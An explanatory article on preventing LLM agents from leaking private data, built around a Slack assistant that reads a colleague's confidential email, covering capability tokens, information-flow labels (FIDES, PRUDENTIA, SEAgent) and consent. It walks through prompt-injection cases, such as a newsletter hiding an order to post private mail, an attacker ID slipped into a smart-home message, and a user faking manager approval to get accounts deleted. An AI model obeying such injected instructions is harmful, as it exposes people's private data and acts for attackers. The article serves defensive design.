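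Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o only needed the model to reply with particular text, which a check on tool calls can't stop. Others used a tool-call argument that the policy left unprotected, or a field that nobody had marked as untrusted. Ana's company would probably have more gaps like these because it can't list everything its staff will ask for. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao finalized each AgentDojo policy before the tests, but they wrote it from the benchmark's own tool and task descriptions. The attacks also came from the benchmarks, not from someone who had studied AgentCap's rules.

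### IntentCap: one source for each field

AgentCap accepts a channel if any trusted text supports it. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) proposes a stricter rule in its prototype, IntentCap. IntentCap divides a permission into fields and lets only one kind of source fill each field.

- The user's request supplies the goal, the selected items, the destinations and any approvals.
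- Workflow instructions, such as a company manual, supply the procedure.
- The tool's description supplies the form of the call and the scope of its credentials.
- The running environment, which includes emails and other tool results, supplies observed values.

Software labels each input by where it entered the system. A language model then drafts a lease, a short-lived capability for one operation, and a fixed program accepts or denies the draft. The lease may narrow what the user authorised but never widen it, which Zheng and colleagues call monotonic narrowing. If Ana names two channels, the model may draft a lease for one of them or shorten the time limit, but it may not add a third.

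For the cover plan, the lease would contain #cover, a pointer to the words in Ana's request that name it, and a limit of one post. The newsletter can't supply such a pointer for #general, so the checker denies that draft. The same check helps with honest mistakes. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, an agent mistakes a table heading in a PDF for the name of the place where it should file a report. The checker would reject that name because the user's request doesn't support it. Ana's vaguer request to "let the team know" names no channel, so the program would have to ask her for one.

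Zheng and colleagues tested the checker by replaying events from four benchmarks. It approved nothing unsafe in 3,746 security-sensitive events, covered all 3,813 harmless reference actions, and passed 2,554 of 2,556 applicable checks against known answers. When they treated all four sources as a single trusted one, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 (94%) of the 3,823 events it should have denied. Merging only two kinds of source produced error rates of 43% to 50% in the three pairs they report. Keeping the sources separate therefore seems to matter a great deal, at least for these events. They have not yet measured how often attacks succeed against a complete agent, how much delay the checks add, or whether an attacker could fool the labelling.

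Neither system checks whether the text of a post is suitable for the people who will read it. In IntentCap, text from a document may fill the body of a report but may not determine where the report is sent. Santos-Grueiro's system likewise allows an email's body into a field for plain data, as long as it doesn't affect who the recipient is or whether the message is sent. If Ana asks for a cover plan in #cover and a closure notice in #general, she has authorised both channels, and either post could include text from email A.

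### Whether capabilities can forbid a flow

Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which covers what a program may access directly, from authority, which includes what it can obtain through other programs. A program without permission to read a file still has authority to read it if another program sends it copies. Ana's colleagues have no permission to open her mailbox, but an assistant that copies her mail into #general gives them authority to read it. Nobody's permissions change, so an audit of permissions would not reveal the leak.

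Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, describes a customer who lets an untrusted program process confidential data and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data on. Restricting its access to other files doesn't solve this, because the program already has the data it could leak. Lampson sorts the possible leaks into three groups.

- Storage: the program remembers the data until its owner calls it, or writes the data to a file that the owner can read.
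- Legitimate channels: the program encodes the data in something it has to send anyway, such as the bill for its services.
- Covert channels: the program varies its load on the computer, and another program measures the effect.

The assistant has to write something in #cover, so its post there is a legitimate channel. Lampson's simplest solution is total isolation, where the program keeps no memory and calls no other program, but he considers this impractical. A weaker rule lets the program call other programs if they are trusted or under the same restrictions. According to Heute, Mac's finance bot broke this rule because it couldn't post to Slack itself but could message a bot that did.

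Lampson would have the caller determine everything the program puts into legitimate channels. Ana would then have to write the post herself or limit the assistant to a fixed form, such as "Cover is arranged from [month] to [month]". Lampson estimates that a restricted form can reduce the leak through a bill to a few bits or tens of bits, and that eliminating it takes much more.

In 1984 Boebert argued that a system with only capabilities can't enforce the no-write-down rule, which forbids a program that handles secret data from writing where less trusted programs can read. Suppose a system has a secret file and an ordinary file. A secret program may read both but write only to the secret one, while an ordinary program may read and write the ordinary one. As Miller and colleagues retell it, Boebert's attack has three steps.

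1. The ordinary program stores its own capability for writing to the ordinary file inside that file.
2. The secret program reads the ordinary file, as the rules allow, and obtains the capability.
3. The secret program uses the capability to copy secret data into the ordinary file.

Miller and colleagues reply that Boebert assumed capabilities can travel wherever data can. Most capability systems use separate operations for the two, so they can let the secret program read data from the ordinary file but not obtain capabilities from it, and the second step fails. Miller and colleagues also cite a formal proof that systems with separate controls can enforce the rule. Miller and Shapiro quote Boebert's later description of his paper as "no more than an offhand remark".

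Miller and colleagues do accept his result for systems that can't distinguish capabilities from data, which can happen when a capability is just a string of characters. Language models have the same problem because everything in their context is text. If Ana's program put a signed token for #general into the context, an injected instruction could make the assistant include the token in a post, and anyone who read the post could try to use the token. The program should keep tokens outside the context and let the model refer to them by a tool's name. As a further safeguard, AgentCap's gateway accepts a token only from the agent it belongs to.

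The reply to Boebert does not help Dana if the assistant starts with both permissions. In Boebert's example, the secret program begins without the right to write to the ordinary file and has to obtain it by a trick. Ana's assistant already has one token for reading email A and another for posting in #general, so it can copy the text. Capabilities alone can prevent this only if no session has both tokens and sessions that can read the email cannot pass its contents to sessions that can post in #general.

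### Keeping the two permissions apart

A company can withhold one of the tokens. An assistant that can read mail but can't post could still draft the cover plan for Ana to paste into Slack. An assistant that can post but can't read mail could announce an office closure that Ana describes to it, but couldn't summarise her emails.

AgentCap's rule against forbidden combinations can enforce such a choice by preventing a session from having both tokens at the same time, but the paper does not specify whether an expired token still counts. If it doesn't, the assistant could read email A, wait for the mail token to expire, and then get a token for #general while Dana's news is still in its context. The ban should therefore last for the whole session.

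Such rules can also contradict each other. If the company required a mail token before any post about cover and also banned combining the two, the assistant could never post the plan. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's tool for checking policies in advance found a similar conflict in a customer-service policy, under which nobody could get permission to delete a customer.

*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet et al., 2026) tested the effect of withholding tools from six models. After an ordinary support request, a user claimed to have a manager's verbal approval and urged the agent to delete several accounts. In 58.3% of the 60 trials with every tool available, the agent deleted nothing and either refused or referred the request to someone else. It did so in all 60 trials when the session excluded the administrator's tools.

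Stettler and colleagues work for Skilder, which makes the system, and tested a simulation of its access controls. A set of specialist agents without an administrator did equally well, so the benefit probably comes from withholding the permission rather than from the product. Skilder also lets an agent take on new roles during a conversation and keep its old ones. An assistant that took on a mail role and then a posting role would have both permissions again, unless its available roles had been limited at the start.

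Another option is to split the work between two isolated sessions. One could read mail and post only in #cover, and the other could post in #general but see only what Ana types into it. The mail session must have no way to pass anything to the other, whether by message or through shared notes. Information could safely travel the other way, and Miller and Shapiro show how to build a one-way connection for this from two small programs. One program only accepts numbers and the other only returns them, so no data can travel back and no capabilities can travel in either direction.

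| Arrangement | Summary of emails A and B in #cover | Closure notice from Ana in #general | Dana's email in #general |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session reads mail and posts in both channels | Works | Works | Possible |
| One session reads mail but can't post | Ana pastes the draft | Ana posts it herself | Only if Ana pastes it |
| One session posts in both channels but can't read mail | Impossible unless Ana supplies the emails | Works | Only if Ana supplies the email |
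| One session has mail and #cover, and an isolated one has #general | Works | Works | Only if Ana supplies the email |

Splitting the work makes some useful tasks harder. When the facilities manager emails Ana to ask for an announcement about the kitchen, the session that can read the email can't post in #general, so Ana has to copy the text into the session that can. Stettler and colleagues add that dividing work among specialist agents creates extra model sessions and messages and makes faults harder to trace.

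A smaller leak remains. If Chen emails Ana alone to complain about Ben, the mail session can read that email and post its contents in #cover, where Ben would see them. Ana's program could prevent this by also narrowing the mail token so that the session can open only emails that both Ana and Ben received. Any email text posted in #cover would then satisfy the permitted-flow rule, as long as nobody else joined the channel. But the program would need a separate session for each audience, and it would have to choose the emails for each task before the agent had read any of them. To let one session read all of Ana's mail and still post safely, the program has to track which emails each post draws on.

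## Labelling the email and checking the post

With information-flow control, the program labels each email the assistant reads with a list of the email's readers. Anything the assistant derives from the email gets a label at least as strict, and before each post the program compares the text's label with the channel's audience. The assistant can then read all of Ana's mail and announce an office closure in #general in the same session, because the label on each post depends only on the emails used to write it.

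### Denning's lattice

The standard model comes from *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976). Denning gives each piece of data a security class and writes A → B if information in class A may flow into class B. When a program combines data from classes A and B, the result belongs to their join, A ⊕ B. In one of her examples, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records. Medical information may go only into files marked "medical", and a report that combines medical and financial information may go only into files with both marks.

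Under mild assumptions, these classes form a lattice, an ordering in which every two classes have a least upper bound, or join. The join is the least strict class that is at least as strict as both. Denning uses very small programs to argue that combined data needs a class at least as strict as that of each part. Suppose the rules let a program write a + b into a file but forbid it to write a there. The program could set b to zero and write the sum, so the ban would be useless. A summary of emails A and B could likewise ignore email B, so it can't safely have readers that email A doesn't have.

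The flow relation must also be transitive. If information may move from A to B and from B to C, a ban on moving it from A to C achieves nothing, because a program could send it through B. A sequence of steps is therefore secure if each step is secure, so software can check an agent's calls one at a time without knowing what the agent will do next.

Denning argues that a practical system needs access control as well as labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends the same combination for agents, with labels added to narrow permissions.

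### Labels with owners

Dana chose the readers of email A, and Chen chose the readers of email B. No central authority classifies the messages in Ana's mailbox, as one can in a military system. Myers and Liskov (1997) proposed labels for this situation in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*. Each label lists the data's owners and, for each owner, the people that owner allows to read the data.

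```
email A:  {Dana: Ana, Ben, Dana}
email B:  {Chen: Ana, Ben, Chen}
summary:  {Dana: Ana, Ben, Dana;  Chen: Ana, Ben, Chen}
```

The effective reader set contains only the readers on every owner's list, which for the summary is {Ana, Ben}. A reader can also be a group, such as "all staff". A program may write data to an output channel only if the channel's readers are a subset of the effective reader set. This permitted-flow rule was published nearly thirty years before anyone applied it to a Slack assistant.

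A label that stored only {Ana, Ben} would give the same decision as the full label for every post, but it would not record who could change that decision. If Dana adds Chen to her list, the summary's effective reader set grows to {Ana, Ben, Chen}. Myers and Liskov call this change declassification. Chen can't make it for her, because each owner controls only their own part of the label.

### Working the sets

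FIDES uses a simpler label with one reader set, and it joins labels by intersecting their reader sets. The summary's readers are therefore {Ana, Ben, Dana} ∩ {Ana, Ben, Chen} = {Ana, Ben}.

| Text | Reader set | Destination | Audience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of A and B | {Ana, Ben} | #cover | {Ana, Ben} | Allow |
| Summary of A and B | {Ana, Ben} | #general | All 120 members | Deny |
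| Summary of A and B | {Ana, Ben} | Direct message to Dana | {Ana, Dana} | Deny |
| Summary of A alone | {Ana, Ben, Dana} | Direct message to Dana | {Ana, Dana} | Allow |

Dana is not allowed to receive the joint summary, even though half of it comes from her email, because she never received Chen's list of free weeks.

The direction of the comparison is easy to get wrong. Costa and colleagues write S ⊑ R when data with readers S may go to a channel with readers R. The symbol resembles ⊆, but for reader sets it means S ⊇ R, because a label with more readers is looser and information flows from larger sets to smaller ones. The order is reversed in Denning's example with the records, where a class with more marks is stricter.

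A developer who reads it as ⊆ would build a check that allows email A in #general, since the email's three readers are all among the channel's 120 members. It would block email A in #cover, because Dana isn't in that channel. It would still allow the summary of both emails in #cover, where the two sets are equal, so a developer who tested only that post would miss the mistake.

### How FIDES follows a label through the loop

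Denning favours checking a program's text before it runs, as do Myers and Liskov. An agent has no such text, because the model chooses each tool call after receiving the result of the last one. Microsoft's FIDES therefore tracks labels while the agent is running. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) places it among a growing number of defences that treat tool use as an information-flow problem.

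Each label in FIDES consists of a reader set and a mark that shows whether the source is trusted.

1. **Tool wrappers attach labels.** A wrapper is a small piece of code around a tool such as `read_emails`. It works out each email's readers from the sender and recipients and adds the label to the result. It can label fields separately, so the body of an email can be untrusted while a sender address that the mail server has authenticated is trusted.
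2. **The loop maintains a context label.** This is the join of the labels of all messages in the history. It starts as trusted and readable by everyone, which is the default for the developer's guidance and the user's request. If the loop adds emails A and B to the history, the context becomes untrusted, with the readers {Ana, Ben}.
3. **The model's output inherits the context label.** Software can't tell exactly which parts of the context influenced a sentence, so it assumes that all of them did. "Dana is off for health reasons" therefore has the readers {Ana, Ben} however the model words it.
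4. **The loop checks each call before executing it.** It gives a policy function the label of the call and the label of each argument. If the function returns false, the tool doesn't run. In their tests, Costa and colleagues returned the refusal to the model as a tool result so that it could try another way.
5. **The tool's result gets a label too.** This is the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool read. Data that the tool writes gets the same label, so if the assistant saves email A in a notes file and opens the file an hour later, the note still has Dana's readers.

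In the published FIDES algorithm, ordinary code evaluates the policy before each call. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) contradicts this, claiming that the language model performs all policy enforcement and that an attacker who confuses the model can therefore get past it. The model does decide which calls to propose and which hidden data to open, so a confused model can make FIDES less useful, but it can't skip the check. The paper's alternative is similar to FIDES. Code intercepts each call that writes or shares something, classifies the destination and compares it with all the records the agent has used, which is meant to catch paraphrases and coded references.

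### The two rules

For a call `send_message(c, m)`, let Aud(c) be the audience of channel c, R(m) the reader set of the text m, and I(x) the trust mark of x, either T or U.

- **Permitted-flow rule:** Aud(c) ⊆ R(m).
- **Trusted-action rule:** I(call) = T and I(c) = T, where I(call) is the trust mark of the context in which the model chose the call.

The names come from *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). This version of the trusted-action rule allows the text m to be untrusted but requires the channel to be trusted, because otherwise an email could determine who receives the post. Costa and colleagues also describe a stricter version that requires every argument to be trusted, but under that version Ana's assistant could not post any summary of an untrusted email.

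In pseudocode, the program around Ana's assistant would do the following.

```
after each tool call:
    label = wrapper_label(result)
    if adding result would make the context stricter:
        store result and label under a new name
        add only the name to the history
    else:
        add result to the history

before send_message(channel, text):
    audience = fetch_audience(channel)     # from Slack, not the model
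    if audience is unknown:                deny
    if not (audience ⊆ readers(text)):     deny   # permitted flow
    if trust(call) = U:                    deny   # trusted action
    if trust(channel) = U:                 deny   # trusted action
    send
```

This check requires a post to satisfy both rules. Kolluri and colleagues require only one of them for tools that send data, and Costa and colleagues do the same for Slack channel posts in their tests. Under this approach, called robust declassification, a post that breaks the permitted-flow rule still goes ahead if the model chose it in a trusted context, because no attacker influenced the choice and so the user presumably intended it.

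That seems too permissive for Ana's assistant. If the model misread her "let the team know" and chose #general, the context would still be trusted, so the assistant would post Dana's news there.

An attacker could also exploit the looser policy. The version that Costa and colleagues tested ignores the labels of the arguments when it applies the trusted-action rule, so a model that takes the channel's name from an email would post to whatever channel the email named. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) carried out an attack of this type on CaMeL, an agent that plans its calls before it reads any untrusted data. The owner of a smart home asked the agent to grant access to his daughter, whose ID was in a recent message. The attacker had added a line with his own ID, and the agent followed its plan correctly and gave the attacker access.

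FIDES also has a policy that requires both rules to be met. Costa and colleagues used it for adding people to a calendar event. Under that policy, Ana's request alone isn't enough to send email A to #general. Someone entitled to widen the email's reader set would have to do so first.

### Why labels become stricter

A join can remove readers but never add any. Suppose Ana's assistant has read emails A and B, so its context has the readers {Ana, Ben}, and then opens a complaint that Chen sent to Ana alone. The context's readers are now {Ana, Ben} ∩ {Ana, Chen} = {Ana}, and the assistant can no longer post its summary in #cover. It can't post an office closure notice in #general either, even if Ana dictates the text, because any text the model writes in this context inherits the context label. Trust is lost even faster, since one untrusted email makes the whole context untrusted and blocks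 every post.

Denning describes systems from the 1960s and 1970s in which a process's class could rise but never fall. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the result "label explosion". Eventually every piece of data carries the label "everything", so tracking labels is no longer useful.

One remedy is to keep data out of the context. If adding a tool result would make the context label stricter, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, such as `#read_emails_0`. The model can use this name as an argument, and the loop inserts the real text, with its own label, when it makes the call. The context stays trusted and readable by everyone. Costa and colleagues hid only untrusted data in their tests. Ana's program should also hide trusted data that only a few people may read, because a confidential message from the company's own payroll system would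 otherwise restrict who could read everything the assistant wrote afterwards.

A model given only variable names can forward an email but can't summarise it. FIDES uses a quarantined model for this, an idea from Willison's 2023 Dual LLM pattern. The main model, or planner, sends the quarantined model a question and a list of variables. The quarantined model reads the emails, and its answer goes into a new variable, whose label is the join of the labels of the context and every variable used. An injected instruction can spoil the answer, for example by making the summary empty, but it can't make the quarantined model post anything, because that model has no tools.

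Sometimes the planner must learn something from an email before it can choose the next call. It can open a variable with a tool called `inspect`, but this adds the full text and its label to the context. FIDES can instead limit the quarantined model to a few possible answers through constrained decoding, which prevents a model from producing output that doesn't fit a given form. In an example from Costa and colleagues, the planner asks whether an email contains a meeting request, inspects the yes-or-no answer, and then has the quarantined model extract the details for the calendar.

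The label also records the form of the answer, so a policy can let the planner act on a yes or no from an untrusted email. A yes-or-no answer gives an attacker little room to insert an instruction.

The planner should request the cover plan before inspecting a yes-or-no answer about Chen's complaint, because each answer from the quarantined model inherits the context label as well as the labels of its inputs. If the planner inspects the yes or no first, the plan's reader set shrinks to {Ana}, unless the policy makes an exception for such small answers.

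Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES to help the planner with such choices. It shows the model the label of its context and the policy on each tool. Before opening a variable, the model must explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it intends to make next. It can also ask the user to endorse the data, which lets the planner read it without making the context untrusted.

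When the planner opens one variable without endorsement, PRUDENTIA opens all of them, because the context is untrusted anyway. That is reasonable for trust but would be a mistake for reader sets. Opening email A alone leaves Ana, Ben and Dana as readers, while opening Chen's complaint as well leaves only Ana.

Researchers have also looked for less restrictive labels. Costa and colleagues cite a method by Siddiqui and others that finds which messages influenced a model's answer and regenerates the answer from those messages alone. The new answer can have a less restrictive label because the other messages were not in its context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that estimate how much information an output contains about each input. These would probably block fewer harmless posts, but a low estimate for a post about Dana's health could still be wrong.

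### Three requests

The three requests below go to an assistant that uses variables, a quarantined model and both rules.

**A summary in #cover.** Ana asks for a plan for covering Dana's work, based on this morning's mail.

1. The planner calls `read_emails`. The wrapper labels email A as untrusted with the readers {Ana, Ben, Dana}, and email B as untrusted with the readers {Ana, Ben, Chen}. Both labels are stricter than the context, so the planner receives only two variable names.
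2. The planner asks the quarantined model to write a plan from the two variables. The plan goes into `#query_llm_0`, which is untrusted and has the readers {Ana, Ben}.
3. The planner calls `send_message(channel="#cover", text=#query_llm_0)`. The audience is {Ana, Ben}, so the permitted-flow rule holds. The planner chose the call and the channel from Ana's request alone, so the trusted-action rule holds too, and the message appears.

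If the planner had read the emails itself, the program would block the post because the context would be untrusted, even though the audience would still fit within the reader set.

**An injected order to post the mailbox in #general.** The morning's emails now include the supplier's newsletter, which hides an instruction to copy private mail into #general. The wrapper labels the newsletter as untrusted and lists the supplier and Ana as its readers, and the loop stores it in a variable. The planner never receives the instruction. The quarantined model may receive it, but can do no more than write something odd in its answer.

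If the planner opens the newsletter anyway and follows the instruction, its call fails both rules. It fails the trusted-action rule because the context is untrusted, and it fails the permitted-flow rule because no email in the mailbox has all 120 members as readers unless the sender wrote to the whole company. If the instruction were to post Dana's email in #cover instead, the call would pass the permitted-flow rule, because Ana and Ben both received that email, and only the trusted-action rule would stop it. Costa and colleagues point out that the permitted-flow rule alone doesn't prevent prompt injection but does limit the damage.

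The newsletter can still block Ana's summary. If the planner includes it, the reader set becomes {Ana} and the post in #cover fails. Anyone who can email Ana could do the same. The program can prevent this by letting the planner request only emails that everyone in #cover may read and having ordinary software select them. Costa and colleagues similarly suggest that when a user wants a password reset link, the planner could ask only for links from trusted senders.

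**A single fact from email A.** Ana asks the assistant to tell everyone in #general which month Dana will be back. The planner calls the quarantined model, which must return one of the twelve months. The answer, March, is labelled untrusted, with readers {Ana, Ben, Dana} and a note that it is one of twelve values. Any post containing it can have at most those readers. The post satisfies the trusted-action rule because the call and the channel come from Ana's request, but the program blocks it because 117 people in the channel's audience are not among its readers.

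A policy could make an exception for small answers here too, but the case for it is much weaker, because a month that is safe for the planner to read can still be private. A company could sensibly accept small answers under the trusted-action rule but not under the permitted-flow rule. If it required a post to satisfy only one of the two rules, this post would go out without Dana's agreement.

### What the guarantee leaves out

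Costa and colleagues prove that their loop can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Suppose two mailboxes, d₁ and d₂, differ only in their private contents. In one, Dana writes about a medical leave, and in the other about a holiday. Take the calls that the agent made with the first mailbox, and let g be their combined effect. Explicit secrecy requires that repeating exactly the same calls with the second mailbox leaves everything public in the same state:

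if d₁ =ᴸ d₂, then g(d₁) =ᴸ g(d₂),

where =ᴸ means that the public parts are identical. Private text therefore can't reach #general through the calls themselves.

However, the agent might have made different calls with the second mailbox, and the definition does not account for that difference. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to post the standard rota notice in #general if anyone will be away next month. The notice is a public file that the planner passes on as a variable, so its reader set is everyone. The permitted-flow rule checks only this text and allows the post. Colleagues who know about the arrangement can then infer that somebody will be away.

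Denning calls this an implicit flow. Her example is "if a = 0 then b := 0", where b starts with another value. Anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even if the program never executed the assignment. Ana's program could also compare the audience with the label of the call. That would stop the rota notice, but it could not hide that no notice appears in quiet months. Explicit secrecy also does not cover timing or the length of network messages.

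A refusal can also leak information. Denning warns that a program could deliberately cause violations that depend on a secret, so that anyone who can read the record of aborted operations could work it out. Myers and Liskov prefer to check programs before they run, partly because a failure at that stage reveals nothing about the data. An agent's checks have to happen at run time, so the program should report refusals to Ana and never in the channel.

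The guarantee also depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its headers and acknowledge that people may have shared it more widely. In that case the label lists too few readers, which only blocks harmless posts. FIDES's default label for the user's request is more dangerous, because it is public unless the developer changes it. If Ana types "Dana is having surgery, so please arrange cover", the assistant could post the news of Dana's surgery in #general without breaking either rule. Ana's program should give her requests a narrower reader set, at least when she mentions a colleague.

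Costa and colleagues mention that a system could also mark a document as trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it. The trusted-action rule is then only as reliable as the classifier. Labels on destinations can also be wrong. In Myers and Liskov's example, a shared printer's label must name everyone who can pick up the pages.

Kolluri and colleagues assume that the tools are trustworthy. A `send_message` tool that also copied each post to an outside log would leak email A after passing every check. Similarly, if an outside company runs the language model, each query sends that company the text of the emails. Costa and colleagues check only tool calls and assume that no adversary can observe these queries, although they note that the loop could check queries too.

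Someone also has to write a policy for each tool, and *SPA* (2026) warns that with policies this detailed, the guarantee depends on every one being correct and complete. Ana's company might write a careful rule for `send_message` but forget that `create_event` puts a title on a calendar the whole company can read. *APPA* (2026) gives each tool a contract that can require a minimum level of trust and an audience within the reader set. It also allows for tools that nobody has labelled yet. A cautious default for Ana's program would treat an unlabelled tool's results as untrusted and readable only by Ana, and anything written with the tool as a post to an unknown audience.

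### SEAgent: labels on tools instead of data

Ji and colleagues' own system, SEAgent, needs much less labelling because it gives fixed attributes to tools, agents and databases, but not to individual emails. It uses mandatory access control, in which central rules apply to every program whatever it tries to do. A tool's attributes record whether it acts on something local, external or physical, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, whether its results are trusted, and whether they are personal. In Ji and colleagues' tests, a language model proposed the attributes and people corrected them.

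While the agent works on a request, SEAgent draws a graph of the information flows. When the agent calls `read_emails`, SEAgent adds an arrow from the agent to the tool, and another one back when the tool returns its result. Before each further call, a decision engine checks the graph against its policies. Each policy has a goal (allow, deny or ask), a path to look for in the graph and a condition on the attributes. One of Ji and colleagues' policies stops an agent from using `send_email` after a tool has returned highly sensitive personal data. A version for Ana could look like this:

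```
Goal deny
Path tool:$A -> * -> tool:$B
Rule A.privacy=="PERSONAL" AND B.args.channel.match("#general")
```

The star stands for any steps in between, including messages between agents. If Heute's account of the Grok Bot leak is right, a policy with a path like this could have blocked that post.

Fixed attributes are rather coarse for Ana's mail. An all-staff announcement and Dana's email both come from `read_emails`, so both count as personal. Once the assistant has read any mail, the policy above blocks every post in #general for the rest of the request, including a closure notice that Ana dictated. The graph shows that the assistant read mail and then tried to post, but not whether the post uses anything from the mail. The policy also allows email A in #office-move, because it blocks only the channels that the company has listed. Reader sets handle both cases without a special rule.

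SEAgent allows any call that no policy matches, so a tool left out of the policies is allowed by default. The check in the pseudocode above instead refuses any post whose audience it can't determine. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that SEAgent's attributes can't change while the agent is running, but they argue that fixed attributes are predictable and easy to audit.

On AgentDojo, SEAgent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.14% to zero, and FIDES stopped every attack that broke its policies. Ji and colleagues tested ordinary tasks on other benchmarks. On one, API-Bank, SEAgent raised only two false alarms, both after the agent had consulted Wikipedia. These figures don't show how many harmless tasks the same policies would block when an agent moves text from email to Slack.

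When a policy's goal is "ask", SEAgent shows the user the path it found and lets them refuse, allow the call once, or always allow this pattern. The last choice adds a permanent exception that takes priority over the general rules. If the exception records the tools but not the channel, Ana's approval of one post in #cover would also allow later posts in #general. SEAgent also asks Ana, as the user, even when the email is Dana's.

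## Whose consent counts and how it is recorded

Suppose Ana types, "Post Dana's email in #general so people know why she's away." There is no attacker, and the assistant has understood her correctly. The post satisfies the trusted-action rule because Ana named both the email and the channel, but it breaks the permitted-flow rule.

PRUDENTIA would send it, because Kolluri and colleagues let either rule suffice and so treat Ana's order as permission to release the email. That is reasonable for the attack they want to prevent, since they assume that the user is trustworthy and that attackers can only tamper with outside data, such as emails and web pages. Their threat model includes Dana only as a possible sender of malicious email and doesn't account for her wish to keep her leave private.

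### Why the permitted-flow rule must always hold

PRUDENTIA allows a post if it satisfies either the trusted-action rule or the permitted-flow rule. Dana's choice of readers affects only whether a post satisfies the permitted-flow rule. When Ana orders a post herself, it satisfies the trusted-action rule, so PRUDENTIA allows it whatever readers Dana chose.

If the company wants Dana's consent to matter, the program has to require "TA and PF". The post is then allowed only if PF is true, and because the audience of #general is fixed, Dana's consent must make PF true by widening the reader set. This is an inference from the definitions of the two rules, and Kolluri and colleagues do not draw it. The program also has to keep requiring TA, or an instruction hidden in a newsletter could use the consent Dana gave for Ana's request.

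Ana's order can still count as consent for data that is hers alone, such as a note she emailed to herself. The labels with owners that Myers and Liskov proposed make it possible to treat both cases with one rule. For each owner i of the data in a post, let Rᵢ be the readers that owner already allows, and let Gᵢ be the audience that owner has agreed to for this post, which is empty if the owner has agreed to nothing. The program may post in channel c only if

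Aud(c) ⊆ Rᵢ ∪ Gᵢ for every owner i.

If a post draws only on email A, Dana's agreement to share it with all staff is enough. If it also draws on email B, Chen must agree too, as the owner of that email.

### Who is entitled to agree

Most agents ask their user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions. In the systems that label data, users can often label their own request but not outside data or tools. Ana is an obvious person to ask because she is at the keyboard, the program can identify her, and she knows why she wants the post. But she is only a reader of email A, and permission to read something doesn't include permission to share it. If the assistant refused, she could still paste the email into #general herself, but the refusal would at least remind her that Dana wrote to two people.

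The sender has a better claim because they chose the readers. The program can also identify the sender from the headers if the mail server has authenticated the address. But people often write about somebody else. If Chen emails Ana about Ben's illness, Chen's agreement to a wider audience doesn't mean Ben has agreed.

That is an argument for asking the person described. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, counts a disclosure against that person's consent as a violation even if it leaks nothing in the information-theoretic sense. In *It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025), a study of what agents disclose about other people, one participant judged messages in which a friend's agent told a mutual friend about the participant's recent traumatic experience. The study suggests that an agent that knew each person's boundaries could avoid disclosures that those involved would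 reject, even when general norms seem to permit them. Dana might be happy for everyone to know her dates while another colleague would object, and the only way to know is to ask them.

Headers don't show whom an email is about, so Ana or a classifier would have to identify the person. Asking that person for consent can also do harm. If Chen complains to Ana about Ben, a message asking Ben whether the assistant may share the complaint would reveal it to him. The program can avoid this by treating the request for consent as a post. Ben isn't among the complaint's readers, so the program can't ask him until Chen agrees to let him see it.

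The employer runs the mail server and the Slack workspace and may have legal duties concerning both, so it is well placed to set limits, such as banning health information from #general even when the person concerned has agreed. It can't consent on Dana's behalf, because then the company could choose any employee's reader set.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) treats the effect of agents on bystanders as an open question and calls for group consent and negotiation when an agent acts for several parties. A simple version for Ana's company would allow a post only if Ana wants it, the sender and the person described agree, and the employer has not forbidden it. Dana sent email A and is also the person it describes, so the program has only one person to ask.

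### Consent under the GDPR

If European data protection law covers Ana's company, an answer from Dana may have to meet a legal standard too. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) quote the definition in Article 4(11), under which consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" and expressed by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under this definition, silence from Dana is not consent.

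An employee's consent is often doubtful because it may not be free. The EDPB thinks employees are unlikely to be able to refuse their employer without fearing the consequences, so it advises against relying on consent for most processing of data at work. It allows exceptions, such as when a film crew plans to film part of an office and anyone who objects gets an equivalent desk elsewhere during the filming. Dana's consent could be free in the same way if Ana and Ben arranged cover whether or not she agreed, and her refusal had no other effect.

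Consent is also only one of six legal bases in Article 6, so the company might lawfully use Dana's dates to plan cover without her consent. Using health information also requires an exemption, such as explicit consent, because Article 9 otherwise bans most uses of sensitive data. Even with valid consent, the company must still meet its other duties, including using no more data than the purpose requires. Announcing that Dana is away until March would be easier to justify than posting her whole email.

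The program can't resolve these legal questions. It can require Dana's agreement before allowing the post and leave the company to determine the legal basis. A recorded "yes" would show that she permitted the post, but it wouldn't prove that she felt free to refuse.

### Six ways to give permission

The forms of permission that people can give an agent differ in what they change.

| Form | Example | Effect |
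|---|---|---|
| Standing rule | Dana lets the assistant tell all staff the dates of her absences until December. | Widens the reader set for every post that fits the rule. |
| Approval of one post | Dana approves one sentence for #general. | Widens the reader set of that sentence, once. |
| Approval of a plan | Ana approves "read today's mail, then post a summary in #cover". | Fixes the steps and the channel before the text exists. |
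| Choosing a file or channel | Ana clicks #cover in a list. | Shows which channel she means. |
| Endorsement | Ana vouches for a to-do list that Chen emailed. | Makes the list trusted but leaves its readers unchanged. |
| Declassification | Dana adds all staff to the readers of email A. | Widens the reader set of the whole email. |

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. Users can set the scope of the agent's access in 16, approve individual actions in 15, and write rules in 14. None lets users label data, so none offers a direct way to widen a reader set.

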